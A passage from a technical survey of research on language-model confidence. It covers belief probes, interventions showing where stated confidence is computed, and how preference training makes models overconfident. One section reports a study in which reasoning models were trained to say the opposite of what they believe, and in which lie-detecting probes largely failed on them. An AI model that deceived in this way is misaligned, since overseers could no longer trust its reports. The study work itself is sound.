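The first is accuracy on questions where the model should have true beliefs. If the signal helps explain why the model performs well, it has to be right fairly often. But on any practical test set, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to confirm online. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had trained to recognize true sentences. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When the test included negated sentences, accuracy fell to 40–60%, even after some training on other negations.

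The second condition, coherence, addresses that failure. A belief shouldn't change when someone rephrases the sentence, and belief in a sentence should go with disbelief in its negation. An evaluator can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model can't give both "even" and "odd" a high probability. Coherence alone isn't enough, because a signal for "most Westerners believe this" could be just as coherent.

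The third condition is uniformity, meaning that the same decoding method works across subjects. The fourth is use, meaning that the model relies on the signal to produce its output. A researcher can test use by altering the signal and checking whether the output changes as it should.

Some skeptics reject the project, arguing that a language model only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the method the model learned. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so was useful. Their reply shows that a language model could have beliefs, but we need evidence about a particular model to tell whether it has any.

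Another objection is that belief doesn't require a single internal signal. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, attributes a belief to a model when its answers to several related questions agree, and it found more agreement in larger models. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief rely on behavior alone. They prefer internal evidence for language models because these models do little besides produce text and researchers can inspect every activation. The first reason has weakened since 2024, because agents now carry out long tasks in which their choices can reveal what they take to be true.

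Uniformity is the easiest condition to dispute. A model that tracks the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another might still have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein agree that it would in some sense. They defend uniformity on practical grounds, because if a signal works differently in every subject, no one can use it to find out what the model believes in a subject without labels. By that standard, the poor transfer of Kale's predictors between domains is evidence against a single signal for confidence.

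A correctness probe that reads only the question could at most reveal the model's belief about its ability to answer. To show a belief about a particular answer, the probe's signal has to differ between right and wrong answers to the same question.

The hardest tests use models that say the opposite of what they believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to do this and confirmed their hidden beliefs from their written reasoning. Probes and a classifier based on token probabilities had detected lies in models prompted to lie, and did better on more capable models, but all of them were much less accurate on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. Good results on ordinary questions therefore don't establish that a probe will detect what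 a model believes when it says something else.

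## Whether the stated number comes from the internal estimate

A probe can show that a model's activations predict whether its answer is right, but not that the model uses this information when it states its confidence. The stated number may report an internal evaluation of the answer (the readout account). Or it may be a manner of speaking that the model learned separately (the habit account), for example from texts in which people sound sure about famous places and hesitant about obscure ones. Models also tend to be more accurate about famous places, so such a habit alone would make stated confidence correlate with accuracy and with a probe's estimate of it.

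Correlations therefore can't decide between the accounts, so researchers have to intervene on the activations.

### Confidence stored just after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) ran several such interventions on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They showed the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model's answers were right 77% of the time, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71.

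The experiments focus on two tokens, the newline right after the answer and the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model writes its label. Activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, and the request for confidence came after the newline, so any confidence signal at the newline must have formed before the model processed the request. The token after the newline served as a control.

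Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations at one token. The researchers took 25 answers with very high stated confidence and 25 with very low, and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Adding this difference at the newline raised the stated confidence of other answers, and subtracting it lowered their stated confidence. The effect peaked in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62 at the newline, and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon. Steering at the control token had no effect.

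Patching tests whether one token carries enough information to restore a rating. The researchers hid the answer by replacing its tokens with averages from other answers, which lowered stated confidence to the bottom label. They then restored the original activations at one token in one layer. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the control token. In the reverse experiment, they left the answer visible and replaced only the newline's activations with an average, which partly disrupted the ratings.

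The newline activations might encode the content of the answer rather than a confidence signal. To check this, the researchers swapped these activations between questions. When a high-confidence answer received the activations from a low-confidence one, its stated confidence fell. The opposite swap raised the stated confidence of the low-confidence answer. Swaps between answers with similar confidence didn't produce these shifts.

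Attention blocking prevents one token from receiving information from another. In a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking its access to the control token. Blocking the colon's access to the newline changed about 21%, mostly in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline's access to the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. The newline therefore seems to collect information from the answer, which the colon retrieves in later layers. Kumaran and colleagues call this cached retrieval.

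The newline carries only part of the information about the answer that affects the rating. In the longer prompt with ten labels, hiding the answer from every later token changed 70% of the ratings, and restoring only the newline's access reduced this to 40%. The rest of the information probably passes through the instruction tokens. Those tokens come after the newline, so the model may still do part of the evaluation when it is asked for a rating.

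The patching and swapping results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, replacing the newline's activations with an average had no effect, probably because the written reasoning carried the same information.

These experiments are strong evidence that stated confidence depends on something the model computes as it processes the answer, but weaker evidence that the model is evaluating whether the answer is correct. All 50 answers used to build the steering vector were correct, so the vector separates answers by stated confidence, not accuracy. A habit of stating high confidence on familiar subjects could also produce a signal at the newline.

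### More than token probabilities

Stated confidence could also be a readout of something simpler, the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with variance partitioning. They fitted one regression that predicts stated confidence from token probabilities and another that also uses the activations at the newline. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in stated confidence that a regression explains on held-out answers, and the contribution of the activations alone is

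$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{token}}$$

The average log probability of the answer's tokens explained 8.4% of the variation. Six summaries together, including the lowest and highest token probabilities, explained 10.0%. Adding the newline's activations at layer 40 raised this to about 48%. The share depends on the fitting method, since a regression with a different penalty explained about 75% from the activations alone.

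The six summaries describe only the tokens the model chose, and the regression allows only linear relations. The probabilities of other possible answers, or a nonlinear relation, might explain more. But activations at the token just before the answer determine the answer's first token, and interventions there had no effect on stated confidence. This also counts against a simple readout of token probabilities.

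Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a richer evaluation of the answer. The 38% doesn't establish this, because the regression predicts the model's stated confidence, not whether its answer is right. A bias that raised confidence for certain subjects would also count toward the 38%. Token-probability confidence had a higher AUROC than stated confidence (0.75 compared with 0.71). Repeating the analysis with correctness as the target would show how much of the extra signal helps predict whether the answer is right.

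### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found evidence that seems to favor the habit account. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, mainly in their base versions. One linear probe predicted how often the model would solve a problem in 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that asked only for a solution. A second probe predicted stated confidence, using activations from a prompt that asked the model to rate its chances without solving the problem. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.55 on new questions, and the second reached 0.85.

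Miao and Ungar then measured the angle between the two probes' weight vectors. The cosine of this angle is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model has internal information about when it is likely to be wrong but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites the result as evidence of a readout failure.

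A second comparison used a confidence direction, calculated as the average activation of high-confidence cases minus that of low-confidence cases, and an accuracy direction calculated the same way. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one response.

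Miao and Ungar attribute this reversal to interference from reasoning. However, the combined prompt asked for the confidence rating first, and their method takes activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the reasoning can't have caused the reversal. The request for a solution, or some other difference between the prompts, is a more likely cause.

They also steered stated confidence. To get a wide range of ratings for the same question, they added notes to the prompt, such as one telling the model to assume it is probably wrong. The steering vector is the average difference between high and low ratings within each question. On competition mathematics, steering with this vector moved the average stated confidence of Llama-3.1-8B from 18% at one extreme to 86% at the other.

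Steering vectors from the base models also changed stated confidence in the instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned Llama's stated confidence averaged 87.8% without steering, 11.4% with strong negative steering and 95.8% with strong positive steering. Miao and Ungar suggest that post-training may have left the confidence signal in place but stopped the model from reporting it faithfully. The experiment shows that a direction controlling stated confidence survived post-training, but not whether an accurate estimate did.

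The vector also provides little evidence about where ordinary confidence ratings come from. Comparing ratings of the same question cancels differences in difficulty, so the vector mostly captures how the model responds to notes about how sure to sound. A model can respond to these notes and still report its internal estimate when they are absent.

Other work suggests that a model's stated confidence combines whatever signal it has with a general tendency to sound sure. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the tone of a prompt can raise stated confidence without making it follow token probabilities more closely. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that strengthening 20 internal features associated with uncertainty corrected about 94% of the cases where Qwen3-4B expressed certainty although the situation was uncertain.

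*Wired for Overconfidence* steered the components of Llama-3.2-3B that inflate its stated confidence. On PopQA, this lowered the ECE of the stated confidence from 0.570 to 0.020 without changing the model's answers. Slightly weaker steering gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 compared with 0.161), so the setting with the lowest ECE had probably removed some information about which answers were right.

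The same work tested how stated confidence changes when a right answer replaces the model's wrong one. Confidence rose in some cases and fell sharply in others. A model that holds a false belief would rate the true answer as unlikely, so a fall is not clear evidence against the readout account.

### What the angle between two probes shows

The cosine between two weight vectors doesn't measure how closely the probes' readings agree. Suppose activations have only two components, and both equal a shared signal plus a little independent noise:

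$$a_1 = s + e_1, \qquad a_2 = s + e_2$$

The activations then vary mainly along the direction $(1,1)$. A probe with weights $(1,0)$ reads the first component, and one with weights $(0,1)$ reads the second. Their weight vectors are at right angles, so the cosine between them is 0. But if $s$ has variance 1 and the noise terms each have variance 0.01, the correlation between the two readings is $1/1.01 \approx 0.99$.

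Two readings can also be strongly negatively correlated when their weights point in nearly the same direction. Weights of $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but if the two components are independent and the first has a variance of 0.0001 and the second a variance of 1, the readings have a correlation of −0.98.

The correlation between the readings of two probes with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ also depends on the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations, which describes how they vary together:

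$$\operatorname{corr} = \frac{\mathbf{w}^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{v}^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{v}}}$$

The ordinary cosine is the same formula without $\Sigma$. It gives every dimension equal weight, including the many along which activations hardly vary.

This makes a large difference in real models. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to recognize different kinds of true and false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. The model's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but most of the variation lies in fewer than 100. The formula with $\Sigma$ explained 98% of the differences in how well a probe trained on one kind of statement worked on another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In one of their simulations, the ordinary cosine explained 1%.

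A probe's weights also needn't point along the difference between the averages of the two groups it separates, because the probe may use some dimensions only to cancel noise in others. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the weight vectors of 150 probes with the differences between the group averages. The median cosine was 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for another, even though each pair of vectors came from the same data and concerned the same distinction. This may be why Miao and Ungar found a cosine of up to 0.26 when they compared averages but almost zero when they compared probe weights.

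*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) also infers independence from angles. It trained probes for six aspects of a model's self-monitoring, found average cosines below 0.06, and concluded that the six aspects were structurally independent. But a single shared direction accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance in the differences between group averages.

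Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection and ran further checks. They found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence, then took the top five of each and looked for the combinations whose readings correlated most strongly. The highest correlation in any layer was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. Because this check uses the readings themselves, it would have given a correlation of about 0.99 in the two-component example.

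They also removed all ten accuracy directions from the activations. Removing only one would show little, since in the example the second component would still contain the shared signal. After all ten were removed, a probe could no longer predict accuracy, but the probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its $R^2$. The two signals in these models therefore seem to be only weakly related, even though the cosine below 0.04 was poor evidence for this.

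A weak relation between the probes for stated confidence and accuracy doesn't show how the model produces its number. If stated confidence hardly follows accuracy from one question to the next, accurate probes for the two will also give weakly related readings. The geometry then adds little to what the model's behavior already shows. The stated number could still accurately reflect a poor internal estimate.

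For the same reason, the two sets of experiments don't contradict each other. They also studied different situations:

| | Kumaran and colleagues | Miao and Ungar |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Instruction-tuned, 27 billion parameters | Base, 7–8 billion parameters |
| What the model rated | An answer it had already given | Its chance of solving a problem |
| Where they read activations | Mainly just after the answer | At the end of the prompt, before any answer |
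| What they tried to explain | Changes in stated confidence | The relation between stated confidence and accuracy |

A model could evaluate its answer while processing it, store the evaluation at the newline and report it later, although the evaluation is only loosely related to accuracy.

### Does confidence affect the decision to abstain?

If the stated number reflects an internal evaluation, the same evaluation might affect what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each. Four models first answered every question and rated their answers with the same ten labels as in the trivia experiments. They then saw the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions and got 69% of the rest right, compared with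 64% when it had to answer everything.

The researchers predicted abstention from the two first-round confidence measures, controlling for the question's difficulty, its wording, and how well Wikipedia articles matched it. The last two columns of the table show how much each measure improved the prediction when the other was already included. These columns use pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 when the predictors don't help.

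| Model | Stated AUROC | Token-probability AUROC | Correlation between the two | Added by stated confidence | Added by token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.37 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.32 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.41 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.43 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

Stated confidence was much worse than token-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. With 1,000 questions the standard error is about 0.02, so Gemma's 0.533 is barely distinguishable from chance. Yet stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even when token-probability confidence was also used as a predictor. In Gemma, stated confidence added twice as much as token-probability confidence did.

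Something that affects the stated number therefore also affects whether the model answers, so the number isn't just noise produced when someone asks for a rating. But the independent information in the last two columns is about abstention, not correctness. A habit of sounding cautious about certain subjects could both lower the stated number and make the model abstain more often. The controls for wording wouldn't fully exclude this, because they retained only 23% of the variance in a numerical summary of each question's text.

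Kumaran and colleagues also steered Gemma toward lower or higher confidence as it decided whether to answer. Abstention fell from 66.5% at one extreme to 7.0% at the other. But they defined confidence for this vector as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. The vector may therefore partly represent the choice to abstain, in which case a large effect on abstention would be unsurprising.

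The same problem affects their estimate that 67% of the steering effect worked through a change in confidence. They measured that change partly by the probability of the "abstain" option, which largely determines whether the model abstains. The steering experiment is evidence that the model's preferences among the options play a causal role, but it doesn't show where the stated number comes from.

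Gemma's activations just before the answer predicted both stated confidence ($R^2$ = 0.39) and token-probability confidence ($R^2$ = 0.58). Once a regression included these activations, neither measure improved the prediction of the other by more than 0.003. Kumaran and colleagues infer that both are incomplete readouts of a richer internal state. In the trivia experiments, activations at the token before the answer predicted stated confidence only weakly ($R^2$ of about 0.2). The difference may arise because a model that sees four options can evaluate them before it answers.

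That richer state wasn't much better at predicting correctness. A probe trained on the same activations to predict whether the answer was right had an AUROC of 0.59. The part of the probe's estimate that wasn't already in the two confidence measures predicted abstention no better than chance. So the study found no sign that the model uses a hidden accurate estimate for its decisions but leaves it out of its stated confidence.

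### An experiment that could decide

The missing experiment would change the internal signal for accuracy and measure the effect on stated confidence. It would use one model, one prompt format and the newline position where steering is known to work.

1. Collect many attempts at each question and keep the questions with both right and wrong attempts.
2. Within each question, subtract the average activations of the wrong attempts from those of the right ones, then average these differences over all questions. This gives an accuracy direction that doesn't depend on how hard the questions are.
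3. On new questions, shift the activations along this direction by amounts within their normal variation, and record the stated confidence.
4. Compare the result with equally large shifts along the stated-confidence direction and along random directions.

If the model bases the stated number on its internal accuracy estimate, shifting that estimate toward "right" should raise the number. If the number comes from a separate habit, only a shift along the stated-confidence direction should change it much.

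Right attempts may also get higher stated confidence, so the accuracy direction could contain some of the stated-confidence direction. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with right and wrong attempts that received the same rating. If the original direction shifts the stated number but the new one doesn't, the model has a readout failure, because it uses only part of the accuracy information in its activations when it states its confidence.

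If the shift did not change the stated number, that would be informative only if the same shift changed some other behavior that depends on correctness, such as whether the model keeps or revises its answer. Otherwise, the model might never use the direction, even though a probe can read it.

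## What training on human preferences does to confidence

Preference training tends to make language models overconfident. It may change only the scale of their confidence, or it may also remove information about which answers are right. Most studies of the effect measured calibration but not discrimination, so we can't fully tell from them which explanation is correct.

### The first observations

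Kadavath and colleagues mainly studied pretrained models, but they also ran a quick side experiment on one trained with RLHF. Its token-probability confidence looked badly miscalibrated. Dividing its logits by the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed this on three sets of questions.

A temperature of 2.5 exactly repairs a model that has raised each option's probability to the power 2.5 and rescaled the results to total 100%. For example, if a question's four options start at 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the distortion changes them to about 92%, 6%, 1% and 1%, and the temperature restores the original probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward, and warn that more intensive training might distort confidence in ways that a temperature can't repair.

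The published results for this model include calibration curves but no AUROC. The curves still give some evidence about discrimination, because a calibrated model's resolution equals the variance of its confidence. If the corrected confidence varies and matches accuracy throughout, it must carry information. The result therefore supports a monotone distortion, but it can't show whether the base model's confidence carried more information.

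OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has two calibration plots for a subset of MMLU. GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but the match was much worse afterwards.

These plots count all four options of each question, not only the one GPT-4 chose. A question with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% adds four cases to the plot. Options above 50% are always the model's choice and options below 25% never are, so the high end of the plot shows how often the model's choices are correct, and the low end shows how often the options it rejected are correct.

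Pooling the options also changes the scores. Suppose a model always gives 100% to one of four options and is right 80% of the time. For its chosen answers alone, the ECE is 0.20, and the AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence never varies. With all four options pooled, the ECE is 0.10 and the AUROC is 0.87. The AUROC is higher only because the model usually picks the right option, and a user still couldn't tell from its confidence which of its choices are wrong.

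OpenAI also found that the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so post-training seems to have changed the model's confidence much more than its accuracy. But the plots show only confidence and accuracy, not the number of options at each confidence level, so a reader can't calculate how much information the confidence carried before and after post-training.

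One response was to ask models for their confidence instead of reading it from token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. That advantage is less consistent in newer models. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on MMLU in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*. Stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error than token probabilities for Qwen2.5-14B (15.3% against 16.7%) and Gemma-3-27B (18.4% against 23.8%), but a higher one for Llama-3.1-8B (13.2% against 10.8%).

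Stated confidence can be less informative even where it is better calibrated. It had the lower AUROC in the abstention experiments by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues.

### Why pretraining tends to calibrate a model

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why base models are calibrated and why preference training can undo that calibration. They measured confidence with a form of sampling agreement. For each question, they drew 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence in that answer. In more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer.

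The pretraining loss is the log score of the next token, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its most probable meaning a 70% probability, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that meaning, so that the wordings total 60%, would reduce the model's average penalty from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds improvements this easy to learn, which leaves the model calibrated.

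This argument holds only if the model can predict, before its first word, how likely it is to end up with each meaning, because it writes one token at a time and can't make the adjustment otherwise. A model can probably predict this when asked for the capital of France, but not when given a problem that takes many steps. Base models that reasoned before answering were indeed miscalibrated in mathematics. They were underconfident on school arithmetic, where the most frequent answer was almost always right even though many attempts disagreed with it.

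The researchers tested the condition more directly on Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. They trained a small add-on to each model to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. The closer the add-on's predictions were to the actual distribution, the better calibrated the model usually was.

Preference training uses a different objective. RLHF and DPO favor answers that people prefer, and neither penalizes a model for assigning 95% probability to an answer that is right 60% of the time. Plain reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't penalize this either. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration after such training, though it doesn't rule it out.

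The argument also has little bearing on discrimination. A model that gave every question 60% and was right 60% of the time would have no such improvement left to make. A broader version of the argument would cover discrimination too, because a model that could easily recognize which questions are harder for it could also reduce its loss by lowering its confidence on them. Preference training removes this pressure to keep probabilities accurate, but the model may still contain the information that made them accurate.

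### Which stage does the damage

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, and a model trained with DPO after instruction tuning. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because instruction tuning still uses the next-token loss.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one of two sets of instructions and then applied RLHF. They measured expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia passages, and on MMLU. Instruction tuning generally raised ECE, and RLHF afterwards did not raise it significantly further.

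The choice of instruction data strongly affected calibration. Alpaca, which a GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks, did the most harm. Conversations written by volunteers did less, and one pass through them improved calibration on MMLU, though more passes made it worse.

This dependence on the data may explain the disagreement. The next-token loss encourages calibration on text like the training data, and several passes through a small, repetitive set can produce high confidence that isn't warranted on other questions. The RLHF result is also weak evidence that preference training is harmless. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for that stage, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA largely prevented the damage to calibration. Also, GPT-4 rather than people ranked the answers used to train the reward model.

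*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares base and finished chat versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It calls the chat versions "instruction-tuned", but they also include all later training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the training stages. The paper also tests the chat versions with and without the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into the user's and the model's turns. On MMLU, average ECE was 0.062 for the base models and 0.193 for the chat versions given the same plain prompt. Adding the chat format raised it to 0.220. Accuracy was 3.7 percentage points higher for the chat versions than for the base models on the plain prompt, and the chat format added another 1.1 points.

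The test was probably small. Fifteen of the 18 published accuracies match a whole number of right answers out of 285, which would be five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With 285 answers spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.06. The base models' ECEs could therefore be mostly chance, but the increase after training is too large to be chance.

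### How preferences become extreme probabilities

One proposed cause of distorted confidence is preference collapse, which *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes as a model favoring the preferred answer of a pair more strongly than people do. If 60% of people prefer one answer, the model might give it nearly all the probability.

The mathematics of DPO shows how this can happen. DPO treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the reward for an answer, where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are its probabilities before and after training. If a share $p$ of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, the loss is lowest when the difference between the two rewards equals the log odds of $p$. Rearranging gives

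$$\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \log\frac{\pi_{0,1}}{\pi_{0,2}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\operatorname{logit}(p)$$

A common value of $\beta$ is 0.1, which multiplies the log odds of the preference by ten. If the two answers were equally likely before training and 60% of people prefer the first, the first ends up with 98% of their combined probability. If the data contain only one judgment of a pair, $p$ is 1, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers' log probabilities grows.

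The formula also suggests when training would lose information. If people's preferences follow the odds the model already gave, the added term mostly stretches the scale of the model's confidence. But if people choose an answer for its tone or length, the added term is unrelated to correctness and can change how the model's answers rank by confidence.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the collapse spreads from pairs of written answers to multiple-choice letters, so that the model strongly favors one option whether or not it is right. They fine-tuned four models on 3,000 labeled questions, which cut expected calibration error (ECE) from between 14% and 20% to between 2% and 7% and raised accuracy by one to four percentage points. The starting errors aren't typical, because the researchers chose these models for their poor calibration. They note that the official Llama-3.1-8B was not badly calibrated.

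To explain when such a repair is possible, they define a target, the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. Models less accurate than the target are in the calibratable regime, where training can reach perfect calibration without losing accuracy. More accurate models are in the non-calibratable regime, where some calibration error must remain. They prove that some model with accuracy $a$ has an ECE of at most $2|a - a^*|$, where $a^*$ is the target's accuracy.

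A second method also trained the models on the text of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu's accuracy rose from 62% to 83% on questions from the same sources, but its ECE was 9.0%, compared with 2.4% after the first method. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as the model moving into the non-calibratable regime.

That regime can at most describe what training achieves, because setting the confidence of every answer to the model's overall accuracy always brings the ECE to zero. A low ECE can be just as uninformative when a model is trained for ECE alone. When the researchers removed the accuracy part of their objective, the model drifted toward random guessing, with 25% accuracy and almost no calibration error.

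They also report that the first method greatly reduced confidence in wrong answers and slightly raised it in right ones. That would improve discrimination, but they give no AUROC. Any improvement may also have come from something new the models learned from the labeled questions, so it wouldn't show that they still had the information after preference training.

### Reward models that favor confident wording

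In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a cause of overconfidence in the reward model, the scorer that RLHF trains on people's rankings of answers. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of better and worse answers and added to each answer a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10.

Without the added line, the reward model ArmoRM scored the better answer higher in 92% of pairs. The researchers then gave it two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence of 7 to 10 and one with 0 to 3. It scored the confident copy higher for 97% of the better answers and 87% of the worse ones. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one high confidence, it scored the worse answer higher in 59% of pairs. Tulu 2, a DPO model that can score answers through the reward formula above, had a milder bias and scored the confident copy higher about 60% of the time.

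A language model that fully exploited ArmoRM's bias would write a confidence score of 10 after every answer. The score would then carry no information about whether an answer was correct, even if the model's activations did.

Ordinary RLHF prompts rarely ask for a confidence score, however, so the bias may have little chance to act. Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B both with and without such requests. They tested stated confidence on six sets of questions, with and without written reasoning, which makes 24 comparisons. Averaging their published results gives:

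| Training | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 0.560 | 0.378 |
| Ordinary RLHF added | 0.555 | 0.362 |
| RLHF with some requests for confidence | 0.533 | 0.388 |
| The same, with a retrained reward model | 0.562 | 0.307 |
| The same, with an adjusted reward | 0.563 | 0.298 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF worsened both measures, but the averages hardly changed. When models were prompted to state their confidence, AUROC was below its starting value in 20 of the 24 comparisons. For Llama, it was exactly 0.5 in three comparisons, the score a model would get by stating the same confidence every time. This is the clearest sign in these studies that preference training can remove information from stated confidence. The loss was small, partly because the starting AUROC of 0.560 was already close to 0.5, and the researchers didn't check whether the activations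 still held the information.

They tried two repairs. One retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence after better answers and low confidence after worse ones. The other left the reward model alone and changed how training used its score:

$$r' = r + 2\,(r - \bar r)\,(s - \tfrac12)$$

Here $r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence line, $\bar r$ is the running average of these scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence now increases the reward only when the answer scores above average. Both repairs lowered the ECE considerably, but AUROC only returned to about where it had been after instruction tuning. Most of the improvement beyond that level therefore came from rescaling the stated confidence.

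A DPO version of the repair did more, raising Mistral-7B's average AUROC over 12 comparisons from 0.558 to 0.633. The training pairs had no correctness labels, only better and worse answers with randomly chosen confidence scores. The model may already have had some information that its stated confidence didn't reflect, or it may have learned from the pairs what better answers look like.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

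*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also tests whether a chat model rates an answer differently depending on who appears to have given it. The researchers placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's message and asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They did this for all four options of each MMLU question, so the answer presented as the model's own was often one it would not have chosen.

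| Measure | Rise in confidence when the answer is the model's own | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Verbal label | 0.268 | 0.261 |

These are averages over six open models. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with confidence increases of 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222. The open models also showed it on arithmetic, on questions about misconceptions, and on MMLU questions without options. This shift runs in the opposite direction to sycophancy, in which a model leans toward the user's view. The researchers suggest that a model treats the fact that it gave an answer as a reason to trust that answer.

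The prompts differed in more than the position of the answer. For the stated percentage, one version asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and the opening instruction changed too. Some of the effect may come from these differences in wording.

If confidence had risen by a constant 16 points, the answers would have kept their ranking, and a simple correction could have removed the rise. The actual rise was uneven, and some wrong answers went from almost 0% to as much as 60% confidence when they appeared as the model's own. If right answers stayed well above that level, they still ranked above the wrong ones, but the researchers measured only ECE, Brier score and average confidence. An evaluator who wants to use their remedy of presenting the model's answer as the user's could compare the AUROC of the two versions, since recalibration alone could also lower ECE.

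### A changed scale or lost information

Of the studies discussed here, only Leng et al. report AUROC before and after preference training. The others provide at most indirect evidence for one explanation over another.

| Finding | Discrimination measured? | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues: one temperature largely repairs an RLHF model | No | Monotone distortion |
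| Luo and colleagues: one temperature largely repairs three chat models | No | Monotone distortion |
| Xiao and colleagues: one temperature repairs four models only partly | No | Not a single change of temperature; silent on information |
| OpenAI: GPT-4 is less calibrated after post-training | No | Silent |
| Zhu and colleagues: instruction tuning raises ECE | No | Silent |
| Nakkiran and colleagues: DPO breaks calibration | No | Silent |
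| *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*: confidence rises in the model's own answers | No | Silent |
| Leng and colleagues: ordinary RLHF | Yes | Little change in stated confidence |
| Leng and colleagues: RLHF with requests for confidence | Yes | Some information lost from stated confidence |

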